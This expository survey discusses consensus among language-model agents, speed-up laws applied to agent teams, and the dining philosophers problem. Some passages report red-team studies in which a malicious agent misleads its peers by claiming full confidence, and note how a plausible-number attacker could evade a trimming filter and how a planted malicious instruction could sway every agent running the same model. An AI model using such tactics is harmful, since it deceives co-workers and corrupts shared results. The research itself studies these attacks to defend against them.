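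Serializability keeps data consistent only if each transaction would keep it consistent when run alone. Here, the second agent would have written the same contradiction even if it had started an hour after the first finished, so stricter isolation can't prevent it.

A designer can turn some contradictions into ordinary conflicts by storing each fact once. If both pages take the expiry time from a single setting, two agents that want different values must write to the same cell. The designer can also state a rule that covers both records, such as "the two expiry times must be equal", and have the system check it before accepting any change. Both methods require the designer to foresee the contradiction. Mraz and colleagues leave open how a system could infer such rules from what the user wants. A language model could compare the pages directly, but it could mistakenly let a contradiction through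 or block a harmless change.

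## Consensus models for agents that revise their answers

The two agents that published different expiry times for password-reset links should have agreed on one value first. This is an example of the consensus problem, in which several processes must commit to a single value even if some of them fail. Computer scientists have proved precise limits on when it can be solved. Language-model agents make the problem harder because an agent may change its answer after a majority has formed, and many agents may be wrong for the same reason.

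### The classical problem

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the three standard requirements for consensus before adapting it to language models. A process counts as correct if it follows the protocol and does not fail.

1. Agreement: no two correct processes decide on different values.
2. Validity: if a correct process decides on a value, some correct process proposed it.
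3. Termination: every correct process eventually decides.

Each requirement rules out a useless protocol. Agents that always chose 15 minutes, whatever anyone proposed, would violate only validity. Agents that each kept their own proposal would violate only agreement, and agents that never decided would violate only termination.

The number of failures a protocol can tolerate depends on the kind of failure. A process with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more. Tolerating f crashes takes 2f + 1 processes when messages may be late, as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes for Paxos and Raft, two widely used protocols. With five processes, every decision needs three votes, which are still available if two processes crash. Any two groups of three share a member, so at least one process voting on a later decision also voted on the earlier one.

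A process with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including sending different values to different recipients. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) states the classical theorem that n processes, of which up to f have Byzantine faults, can reach agreement if and only if n ≥ 3f + 1. The theorem assumes that every process can send messages directly to every other, that channels are reliable, and that the network is synchronous, meaning that messages arrive within a known time.

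An honest majority isn't enough when one of three agents is faulty. For example, the coder may receive "15 minutes" from the planner while the reviewer reports that the planner said "24 hours". The coder can't tell whether the planner sent two different values or the reviewer misreported one. With a fourth agent, each honest agent can compare three reports and take the majority. If the agents can sign their messages so that nobody can forge or alter them, the coder can ask the reviewer for the planner's signed message, and the bound on faulty agents no longer applies.

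Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee all three consensus requirements in an asynchronous network if even one process may crash. In such a network, every message eventually arrives, but there is no limit on how long it takes. The other processes therefore cannot tell whether a silent process has crashed or is only slow. If they wait, they may wait forever, and if they go on without it, its late message may be the one that would have changed the decision.

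The proof constructs an order of events that keeps the group undecided forever, but such orders may be very rare in practice. Paxos and Raft avoid the problem by assuming partial synchrony, in which delays eventually become bounded. They never violate agreement, and they finish once the network is stable enough. Other protocols make random choices at certain points and terminate with probability 1. The same uncertainty arises in a team of agents when one has been generating text for ten minutes and may be either reasoning or stuck.

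### A majority that does not last

In an example from Ruan and colleagues, three agents answer 17, 17 and 13 to a problem whose correct answer is 13. A program that stops at the first majority returns 17. If the agents read one another's reasoning first, one of them finds its mistake and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. In Paxos or Raft, a value that a majority has accepted is permanent, but here the majority answer changes from 17 to 13.

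*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports that in debates that began with a 2–1 split and ended in unanimity, the initial majority answer won on 73% to 83% of questions, depending on the model.

Ruan and colleagues therefore replace agreement with a condition on solution quality. They assume a function Q that assigns a score to every solution of a task, although no agent can compute Q. A majority-optimal solution is the best of the solutions that some majority of the agents produced individually. A protocol must ensure that some correct agent eventually outputs a solution, that every output is at least as good as some majority-optimal solution, and that no later output is worse than an earlier one.

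The second condition is weak. In the example, the first two agents form a majority whose best solution is 17, so a protocol that outputs 17 satisfies the condition. If five agents have solutions of quality 1 to 5, the weakest majority has solutions of quality 1, 2 and 3, so the condition guarantees only a quality of 3, the median.

Their protocol, Aegean, works in rounds:

1. The agents elect a leader, which sends the task to all of them.
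2. Each agent returns a solution with its reasoning. The leader waits only until a majority has replied.
3. The leader sends this set of solutions to every agent, and each agent writes a refined solution.
4. The leader again collects replies from a majority. It outputs a solution that has had the support of at least α agents for β consecutive rounds, or starts another round if there is none.

The defaults are three agents, α = β = 2, and a limit of five rounds. In the example, 17 is ahead in the first round. In the second, 13 is ahead and the count restarts, and 13 becomes the output if it is still ahead in the third. If the leader fails, a new one collects the latest sets of solutions from a majority and continues from the most recent set.

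The protocol tolerates agents that stop responding, as long as a majority remains. The paper gives the limit as (N − 1)/2 rounded up, which must be a slip, because with four agents it would allow two to fail and leave only two, which is not a majority.

The proof that quality never falls assumes that an agent's refined solution is at least as good as every solution it has just read. If this were true, one correct solution would be enough for every agent to be correct in the next round. The example violates this assumption, because one agent keeps answering 17 after reading the argument for 13.

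Ruan and colleagues tested the assumption by having a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, exchange answers with a much weaker one, Llama 3.1 8B. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4% and DeepSeek's from 70% to 72%. They take these results as support for the assumption, but Llama's accuracy would have had to reach at least 70% to satisfy it.

Other experiments found that discussion can make answers worse. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that groups of three copies of Qwen3.6-27B fell from 78% accuracy in the first round of debate to 30% and 44% in the next two. Of the 648 agents that had been right, 414 switched to an answer no peer had given and only two adopted a peer's, so conformity was not the cause of the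 drop, which remains unexplained.

The termination proof also has a gap. It shows that the leader can output a solution after two rounds of refinement, but α and β can prevent this. For example, three agents could keep giving three different wrong answers until they reach the limit on rounds.

### What early stopping saves

Aegean also cancels agents that are still writing once their answers can no longer affect the result. Ruan and colleagues compared it with a baseline that waits for every agent, runs a fixed number of rounds and then takes a majority vote. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and IMO contains problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The times come from runs with three commercial models.

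| Benchmark | Accuracy: best single model | Accuracy: baseline | Accuracy: Aegean | Seconds per problem, baseline and Aegean | Output tokens per problem, baseline and Aegean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93% | 98% | 97% | 49.2 and 8.0 | 5,700 and 1,300 |
| AIME | 46.7% | 60% | 60% | 72.5 and 26.4 | 59,900 and 46,000 |
| IMO | 18% | 49.5% | 47% | 543.6 and 198.8 | 73,800 and 64,800 |

Much of the time saved comes from not waiting for the slowest agent. In an average AIME round, the fastest model took 5.8 seconds and the slowest 370.6. The paper's largest speed-up, a factor of 20, is Aegean's gain over a six-round baseline on a heavily loaded server. Token savings are smaller on hard problems, at 23% for AIME and 12% for IMO.

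Requiring an answer to last for two rounds instead of one raised accuracy on GSM8K from 85% to about 98%, while a third or fourth round only added time. The gain may come from giving the agents another chance to correct themselves rather than from filtering out unstable majorities. The choice of models or problems can matter more than these settings. In a separate test, five copies of Qwen3-8B reached 95.8% on AIME, compared with 60% in the main comparison.

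### Agents that have to agree on a number

In Aegean, an ordinary program counts the votes, but in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) the agents have to reach agreement themselves. Each agent starts with a number between 0 and 50 and has no reason to prefer any particular outcome. In each of up to 50 rounds, the agents see all proposals, make new ones and vote on whether to stop. A run succeeds if two thirds of the agents vote to stop when all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

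Anand and Pappas used a similar game with a fixed number of rounds, in which agents see only the previous round's proposals and succeed if they agree on any number. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) used an easier task with no faulty agents, in which agents choose between 0 and 1 by exchanging messages with their neighbours in a network.

| Experiment | Honest agents | Success without faulty agents | Success with faulty agents |
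|---|---|---|---|
| Berdoz and colleagues | 4, 8 or 16, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B | 41.6% overall; 15.8% with the smaller model, 67.4% with the larger | Lower; most failures were timeouts |
| Anand and Pappas | 15, Llama 3.2 3B | 70% | 10% with two, 30% with four |
| Grötschla and colleagues | 4 to 16, ten models | 67% with Llama 4 Scout; 100% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not tested |

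A conventional program could solve the fault-free number game in one exchange by having every agent adopt the smallest proposal. In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Mentioning that malicious agents might exist reduced the larger model's success from 75.4% to 59.1%, although there were none. When one to four malicious agents joined eight honest ones, the group usually ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid result. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), a single outlier also sometimes prevented full agreement in a nearly unanimous group.

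With 15 honest agents, the classical bound allows up to seven Byzantine ones, since 22 = 3 × 7 + 1. The Llama agents often failed with two. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that a suitable protocol exists, because these agents had only a prompt asking them to move towards the other proposals. The figures for faulty agents come from ten trials each, too few to show whether four really did less harm than two. More rounds gave no consistent improvement.

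A classical filter helped far more, raising agreement to nearly 100%. If there are B malicious agents, it removes the B lowest and B highest proposals before an honest agent sees them. With B = 1, for example, it reduces 3, 20, 21, 22 and 49 to 20, 21 and 22. With no malicious agents, removing six proposals from each end also raised agreement, from 60% to 100%, so some of the filter's benefit comes from narrowing the range. The filter continued to work beyond the theoretical limit because the malicious agents always pushed towards the extremes, but an attacker that proposed plausible numbers could evade it.

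When agents answer questions, a malicious agent can lead the others to wrong answers instead of stalling them. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested a group of four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary. Under an earlier method that relies on each agent's stated confidence, the adversary claimed complete confidence, and the strong agents' accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 85% to 17%. In the researchers' method, each agent scores the others' answers itself and discards some of the lowest-scoring ones. With this method, accuracy fell only from 83% to 82%. These figures come from 30 questions, but the drop to 17% is too large to be chance.

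All the number-game results come from small models. Stronger models from 2025 scored perfectly on the easier task, which suggests that current models would do better, but none of these studies tested such models with faulty participants.

### Opinions that do not average out

Another family of consensus models represents an opinion as a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability an agent gives to a claim. At each step, every agent moves to a weighted average of its own opinion and its neighbours':

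x(t + 1) = W x(t).

The list x(t) contains all opinions at time t, and W contains the weights, which are nonnegative and sum to 1 for each agent. In a suitably connected network, the opinions converge, and the pattern of connections determines how fast.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested whether language models revise their answers by averaging. If an agent changes its answer from x to x′ after seeing a peer's answer y, the weight it gives the peer is λ = (x′ − x)/(y − x). An agent at 0.35 that sees 0.65 and moves to 0.50 has λ = 0.5. If it moves to 0.29 instead, λ is −0.2, which no averaging model allows. Across eight open models, between 4.7% and 24.2% of updates moved away from the peer's answer.

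Small biases in each exchange can add up. In groups of 12 agents that discussed false claims, the average belief after eight rounds was 0.73 with Qwen2.5 7B and 0.79 with Gemma 3 4B, but 0.14 with Llama 3.1 8B. Changing the model moved the result by up to 0.82, compared with at most 0.11 for changing the network. The agents exchanged percentages in set phrases without giving reasons, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to real discussions among stronger models.

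### When agents make the same mistake

Majority voting improves accuracy when errors are independent. Suppose five agents are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are right, which has the probability

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 ≈ 0.942.

If all five agents are always right or wrong together, the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

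Real agents lie between these extremes. Suppose each agent is right with probability 0.95 on four fifths of the questions, but with probability 0.2 on the rest, which contain a trap. Each agent's overall accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 80%. A majority vote of five agents is right 99.9% of the time on the ordinary questions but only 5.8% of the time on the trap questions, which gives 81.1% overall. Adding more agents lowers this towards 80%, because the majority becomes more likely to be wrong on the trap questions.

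*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. If the agents' errors are independent once their shared circumstances are fixed, then as the number of agents grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the probability of circumstances in which each agent is more likely to be wrong than right, which is 20% in the example. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) derive a similar lower limit on the error rate from a different statistical model. They also recommend basing the number of votes needed for approval on how serious each kind of error is, instead of always using a simple majority.

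Measured errors are strongly correlated, even between different models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), estimates by different small models had a correlation of 0.591. Thirty such estimates are equivalent to 30/(1 + 29 × 0.591) ≈ 1.65 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

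Stronger models may not make agents' errors more independent. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more correlated among accurate models and among those from the same developer. Shared training can also produce agreement that looks like the result of discussion. In *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026), groups moved towards the value the model already favoured, whether they started with estimates of 15 or 90 for a known quantity.

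These correlations undermine bounds on the number of faulty agents. The condition n ≥ 3f + 1 gives the number of failures a protocol can survive, but not the probability of more than f failures. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of following a malicious instruction in a document. If these events were independent, the chance of more than f failures would be 1.4% with four agents (f = 1) and 0.4% with seven (f = 2). But if all the agents run the same model and read the same document, they may either all follow the instruction or all ignore it. The chance would then stay at 5% however many agents there are.

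*The Six Sigma Agent* treats a language model's errors as crash faults, so that 2f + 1 agents suffice to tolerate f faults. This works for a vote if a reliable program waits for all the answers and at most f are wrong. But a mistaken agent still votes, unlike a crashed one, so if a program with five agents stops after the first three replies, two wrong answers can outvote the correct one.

### Committing to a value or finding the right answer

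A consensus protocol is the right tool when the agents need to commit to one value and any valid proposal will do, as when they decide which agent holds a lock, which version of a file goes live, or which agent leads the next round. The main danger in these cases is disagreement. Conventional software can run the protocol while the agents only propose values, and it could also settle the expiry time of the password-reset links.

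If the agents all agree that 15 minutes is a safe expiry time, their unanimity is only weak evidence that it is. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, between 94% and 99% of initially divided groups were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, compared with about 36% when agents only reconsidered their answers alone. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found the same majority accuracy, 77.35% over 4,900 questions, whether agents read one another's full reasoning or only reflected on their own. Exchanging reasoning used 57% more tokens.

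Unanimity is least reliable on the hardest questions. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on 59% of the questions in a standard medical benchmark, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a benchmark for specialists, all eight agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

Asking the model to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 unanimous votes tested. Adding retrieved evidence against the answer overturned 14% to 26.5% of wrong votes and 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. Since most wrong votes remained even with the new evidence, a designer with a hard question should focus on checks that don't depend on the agents' opinions, such as running a program's tests or consulting a primary source. The diagnosis workflow of Bollig and colleagues would also need such a check, since its loop ends when the two models agree.

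## Laws of parallel speed-up tested on agent teams

Extra agents add little accuracy when they all make the same mistakes, but they can still save time by dividing the work. Parallel computing has laws for how much time this can save. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested the best-known one, Amdahl's law, on teams of language-model agents, and then let the agents divide the work themselves.

The researchers expect Amdahl's law to apply to agent teams because these teams share four properties with networked computers: independence, communication, concurrency and fallibility. The law depends mainly on concurrency. The researchers concede that agent teams differ from networked computers in having ambiguous messages and errors of meaning, but these differences affect overhead that the law leaves out.

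### Amdahl's law

Suppose one agent needs time T₁ for a job, and N agents can divide a fraction p of the work evenly. The remaining fraction, 1 − p, has to happen in sequence. The team then needs

T_N = (1 − p)T₁ + pT₁/N,

so its speed-up is

S(N) = T₁/T_N = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

For five agents, this gives a speed-up of 1/(0.1 + 0.18) ≈ 3.57 if 90% of the work is parallel, 1/(0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 1.67 at 50%, and 1/(0.8 + 0.04) ≈ 1.19 at 20%. Even with unlimited agents, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 10, 2 and 1.25 in the three cases.

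The derivation assumes that the total amount of work is fixed, that the parallel part divides evenly and that coordination takes no time. Real teams usually violate the last two assumptions, so engineers treat the result as an upper bound on speed-up, not a forecast. The law is therefore consistent with a team of five taking longer than a single agent.

### Work assigned in advance

Each job in the experiments consisted of 20 subtasks, and each subtask was to write one Python function in its own file. The three jobs were a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data, and a program for drawing SVG images. Each job had three versions. In the highly parallel version, 2 subtasks formed a chain, compared with 10 in the mixed version and 16 in the highly serial one. The remaining subtasks were independent. In a chain, each function uses the one before it. For example, the variance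 function uses the mean function, which uses the sum function.

Each team had one to five agents, all running the same model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2). With five repetitions of each combination, each experiment had 3 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 5 = 675 planned runs.

In the first experiment, a program assigned all subtasks before the start and gave the whole chain to one agent. Teams gained most on highly parallel jobs, less on mixed ones and almost nothing on highly serial ones. Amdahl's law predicts this order, but so does any theory in which agents have to wait for unfinished work. Comparing the speed-up with the law's upper bound is a stricter test. On highly parallel jobs, the speed-up averaged 2.19, while the bound averages 2.74 for teams of two to five. Most of the shortfall came from GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

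### Why a team can beat the bound

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the speed-ups on highly parallel jobs were not significantly below the bound. The difference would have been significant if all of them had been lower, so some must have reached or exceeded the bound.

Amdahl's law is a mathematical result, so a team can beat it only if one of its assumptions doesn't hold. Here, the formula adds the time for the chain to the time for the other subtasks, as if the chain had to run alone. In the experiment, one agent worked on the chain while the others worked on independent subtasks. If all subtasks take equally long, a team of five needs at least the time for four subtasks, because 20/5 = 4, and at least the time for the chain. The best possible speed-ups are therefore higher than the bounds in the paper:

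| Version | Subtasks in the chain | Parallel share p | Amdahl's bound for five agents | Best speed-up when the chain overlaps with other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 0.9 | 3.57 | 20/4 = 5 |
| Mixed | 10 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 20/10 = 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 0.2 | 1.19 | 20/16 = 1.25 |

*A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions* (Gunther, 2008) uses a queueing model to show that the same effect occurs when agents share a resource. Suppose each of five agents works alone for nine minutes and then needs a build server for one minute. If all five request the server at the same moment, the last one finishes after 14 minutes. A single agent would need 50 minutes for the same work, so the speed-up is 50/14 ≈ 3.57, exactly Amdahl's figure for p = 0.9. In this model, Amdahl's law describes the worst case of queueing. If the requests are spread out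 so that no agent waits, the speed-up is 5.

Other features of the experiment could have raised the measured speed-ups. The value of p comes from the number of subtasks, although some functions may take longer to write than others. A single agent accumulates the history of all 20 subtasks in its context, which could slow its later calls. The agents themselves reported when a subtask was complete, and no program checked that the tests had passed.

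### Agents that choose their own work

In the second experiment, the agents claimed subtasks themselves and coordinated by message. Mieczkowski and colleagues call these teams decentralised and those with preassigned subtasks centralised. However, the central coordinator in the first experiment was a program that acted only before the agents started work, so the comparison doesn't show how well a language model would orchestrate a team.

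| Median over all runs | Preassigned | Self-assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-up | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Delay caused by the slowest agent | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speed-up of 0.88 means the team took about 14% longer than one agent. This figure somewhat overstates the team's speed, because the researchers repeated runs up to twice if they reached the limit on rounds, and excluded those that never finished. All 91 repeats were in the second experiment, 60 of them with GPT-5.2.

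Self-assigned agents got in each other's way in three ways:

- **Concurrent writes:** two or more agents edit the same file at once. In one run, three Gemini agents all claimed the first subtask in the first round. One planned to round numbers to two decimal places and another to three.
- **Rewrites:** an agent replaces a file that a teammate wrote in an earlier round.
- **Out-of-order work:** an agent tries to write a function before the functions it depends on exist.

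The software guarded against some of these conflicts. A lock prevented two agents from writing to a file at the same moment, but an agent could still overwrite another agent's changes once the lock was free, an error known in databases as a lost update. The software also stopped agents from claiming a subtask before the subtasks it depended on were finished. Agents could apparently write the code anyway, since one Claude agent reported in 13 consecutive rounds that it had finished the code for subtasks 6 to 16 while it was still blocked on subtask 5.

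Agents exchange more messages as teams grow. Five agents form 5 × 4/2 = 10 pairs that may need to communicate, whereas a coordinator with four workers needs only four channels. Self-assigned teams sent more messages and had more rounds in which an agent communicated without completing anything. In one Gemini run, 45% of replies contributed nothing, including some that only congratulated a teammate.

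A little coordination can help considerably when requirements interact. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), a single agent with access to the tests passed 98% of the cases labelled contradictory. Agents that worked in parallel, each given only its own requirement, passed 38% with the same access to the tests. One hand-off from one agent to the other recovered much of the difference and used about 1.2 times as many tokens as the single agent.

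### Slow agents and token costs

A straggler is an agent that takes much longer than its teammates. Mieczkowski and colleagues measured the delay stragglers cause as the difference between the slowest and the average response time in each round. When tasks were assigned in advance, the median delay was 3.91 seconds on mixed jobs and 1.73 seconds on highly parallel ones, since an agent with a long chain of dependent tasks can hold up the whole team.

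Self-assigned teams had shorter delays, which the researchers attribute to faster agents taking over unfinished work. Shorter replies could also explain part of the difference, because an agent that only reports that it is waiting generates less text than one that writes a function. But the shorter delays did not make up for the conflicts and extra messages.

On highly serial jobs, preassigned teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent and achieved an average speed-up of 1.13. If one agent took ten minutes and cost $1, the team would take almost nine minutes and cost $5.83 at the same price per token. Agents with nothing to do still received and answered an updated task list in every round. In self-assigned teams, token use rose with team size, but speed-up did not.

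A team of agents can also be fast and cheap because its work is poor. In *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), Claude Code's agent teams were the fastest and cheapest method on one benchmark, but their pass rate was only 16.3%, lower than a sequential baseline's. A simple division of the work by files cost 60% more than the baseline and did not improve quality.

### When a larger team is slower

In Amdahl's law, another agent never does harm. Gunther's universal scalability law adds a cost for coordination:

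S(N) = N / (1 + σ(N − 1) + κN(N − 1)).

The parameter σ represents contention, the time lost when agents queue for something only one can use. If κ is zero, the formula is Amdahl's law with σ = 1 − p. The parameter κ represents the cost of keeping the agents' information consistent. It is multiplied by N(N − 1) because each of the N agents may have to exchange data with N − 1 others. If κ is positive, the speed-up has a maximum at

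N* = √((1 − σ)/κ),

and larger teams are slower. Gunther compares this to Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

With the invented values σ = 0.1 and κ = 0.02, the maximum is at √45 ≈ 6.7 agents:

| Agents | Speed-up by Amdahl's law | Speed-up by Gunther's law |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.75 |
| 5 | 3.57 | 2.78 |
| 7 | 4.38 | 2.87 |
| 10 | 5.26 | 2.70 |
| 20 | 6.90 | 1.90 |
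| 50 | 8.47 | 0.91 |

In this example, twenty agents are slower than five, and fifty are slower than one. Mieczkowski and colleagues leave tests of Gunther's law to future work. Their median of 0.88 is consistent with the law, but many combinations of σ and κ would produce the same number. To estimate both parameters, researchers need speed-ups for several team sizes on the same job, preferably including teams smaller and larger than the fastest one.

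*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) extends Amdahl's law with a factor for orchestration efficiency. The factor lowers the predicted speed-up, but the prediction still rises with every added agent, so the formula can't describe a team that slows down as it grows.

The time lost to communication also depends on who communicates with whom. In a model from *Avalon-M1* (2026), each channel takes up a fraction c of an agent's time. If every agent is connected to every other, each of the n agents has 1 − c(n − 1) of its time left for the task. In a reporting tree, where each agent except the top one reports to one superior, there are only n − 1 channels. Each takes time from two agents, so the average left is 1 − 2c(n − 1)/n. With ten agents and an invented figure of 5% per channel, agents have 55% of their time left when fully connected and an average of 91% in a tree. The average can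 hide a bottleneck, because a coordinator connected directly to all nine others would have only 55% left.

Measured teams don't always follow the quadratic pattern. Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, recorded every message and file access made with the agents' standard tools in 1,902 programming runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Among smaller teams, the number of messages grew almost with the square of team size, largely because the agents introduced themselves to one another early in each run. Growth levelled off in the largest teams, of up to sixteen agents, as they began to broadcast messages to everyone. A quadratic curve fitted to small teams could therefore overestimate the number of messages in large ones.

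The task also affected how much the agents communicated. Nearly all of them exchanged messages when each held part of a specification, but a team of sixteen sent hardly any messages to named teammates when each agent owned a step in a processing chain. Requiring agents to coordinate through shared files cut output tokens by about 42% for eight agents on the specification task but added overhead on the processing-chain task.

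Naming one agent as coordinator in its prompt didn't centralise communication around it or reliably improve success. Agents in the main runs could read the hidden tests, so the success rates from those runs are unreliable. The results for coordinators and shared files held in 244 further runs in which agents couldn't read the tests.

### Predicting which kind of team will succeed

Speed-up laws give a team's completion time, but a designer also needs to know whether a team will solve more tasks than a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, fitted a statistical model to this question. A version revised in 2026 compares a single agent with four kinds of team:

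- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a final step combines their outputs without checking them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs three agents and reviews their results.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate with one another.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs agents that can also communicate directly.

The researchers tested nine models: three sizes of GPT-5; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro; and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. One model was no longer available for two of the six benchmarks, which left 260 configurations. Single agents and teams had the same prompts, tools and total computing budget, so each team member had a smaller budget than a single agent.

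| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Best team's success | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | Decentralised |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | 35.0% | Independent |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | Centralised |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% | Hybrid |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | Hybrid |
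| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | Decentralised |

Finance Agent tasks resemble parallel work, while PlanCraft tasks resemble serial work. In a financial analysis, one agent can study the news while others study company filings and operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the item. A team split this into separate jobs for researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting, but only the crafting job was necessary.

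The statistical model predicts the success rate from 20 parameters, including the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the single agent's success rate. It explained 37.3% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373) on configurations that were not used to fit it. A model with four parameters, based on ability, tools and the number of agents, explained 36.0%, so the measures of coordination improved the predictions very little.

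Kim and colleagues also can't separate the effects of overhead, message density, redundancy, efficiency, error amplification and the number of agents. They use one fixed value of each measure for each of the five architectures, so the measures occur in only five combinations, which is too few to determine six separate effects.

The paper's best-known rule is that teams bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The benchmarks mostly fit this rule, though Workbench is an exception. The researchers call it their most robust finding because one coefficient remained significant in a stricter analysis that grouped results by benchmark. But that coefficient shows only that systems do better on tasks where single agents do better. The rule depends on a different coefficient, for the interaction between single-agent success and the number of agents, which the stricter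 analysis did not confirm. The rule has some support from the two benchmarks added in the revision, where it fitted 94% of 16 cases, but each case used only 20 tasks per architecture.

The error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, are also easy to misread as ratios of failure rates. They estimate how coordination failures spread, based on the tokens in recorded runs. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, so the teams' failure rate was 1.18 times as high.

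The statistical model picked the best architecture for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. These configurations came from benchmarks already used to fit the model, and its predictions of success rates were much less reliable for a benchmark left out of the fitting entirely. It also did worse with newer language models. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, it predicted that hybrid teams would do best, with 56% success. Hybrid teams reached 39% to 44%, and centralised or decentralised teams did better in all three cases.

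Most of Kim and colleagues' teams had three or four agents. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while the gains for centralised teams using Gemini 2.5 Pro diminished beyond five. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) used the newer Qwen3.8-27B and divided 100 agents into equally sized teams. Medium-sized teams did better than either 100 separate agents or one team of 100. This experiment measured the quality of the results for a given number of agents, not the time saved, so it doesn't test Amdahl's law or Gunther's.

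## The dining philosophers played by language models

Agents that all need one build server lose time in a queue, but agents that each need two shared resources at once can deadlock. The standard example is the dining philosophers, a puzzle from the 1960s. Language models have played it in experiments, so their behaviour can be compared with results that computer scientists proved decades ago.

### Five philosophers and five forks

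*Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes* (Dijkstra, 1971) describes five philosophers who sit around a table and alternate between thinking and eating. One fork lies between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher can eat the spaghetti only while holding both the left and the right fork.

In the obvious program, each philosopher waits for the left fork, takes it, waits for the right fork, takes it, eats, and returns both. If all five become hungry at the same moment, each takes the left fork and then waits forever for the right fork, which a neighbour holds.

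Dijkstra mentions one remedy, taking both forks in a single step, and develops another that uses a shared record of who is thinking, hungry or eating. A hungry philosopher starts eating once neither neighbour is eating. This prevents deadlock, but two neighbours can still starve the philosopher between them. A fixed lock order also prevents deadlock, because it makes one philosopher pick up first the fork on the opposite side from the others.

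These remedies either coordinate the philosophers from outside or make one behave differently from the rest. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, proved that deterministic philosophers need one or the other. They assumed that all philosophers run the same program from the same starting state, and that each shares information only with its two neighbours, through the forks. In the proof, a scheduler gives each philosopher one step in turn, round after round. Since the philosophers are identical, they are all in the same state at the end of every round. If one of them held two forks, all five would, but there are only five forks, so nobody ever eats.

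### Breaking the symmetry with random draws

Lehmann and Rabin's own solution keeps the philosophers identical but lets them choose at random:

1. Draw left or right with equal probability.
2. Wait until the fork on that side is free, and take it.
3. If the other fork is free, take it and eat. Otherwise, put the first fork back and return to step 1.

With this program, a deadlock has probability zero. Eventually, two neighbours draw different sides in a way that lets one of them eat. The result holds even if an adversary decides who moves next and knows every draw so far, as long as each philosopher keeps getting turns. It also requires that the draws be independent and that the adversary not know future ones. If all the philosophers drew from the same list of random numbers, they would make the same choices and the original proof would apply again.

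The guarantee applies to the group but not to each philosopher, because an adversary can starve all but one of them. A second version of the program prevents this by having neighbours signal when they are hungry and record who ate last.

Lynch, Saias and Segala (1994), in *Proving time bounds for randomized distributed algorithms*, analysed how long the first program takes. According to *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for the probabilistic model checker PRISM, they showed that if no hungry philosopher waits more than one time unit for its next step, somebody starts eating within 13 time units with probability at least 1/8. The chance that nobody has eaten after k periods of 13 time units is therefore at most (7/8)ᵏ, which falls below 1% after 35 periods, or 455 time units. This is a worst-case bound, so somebody usually eats much sooner.

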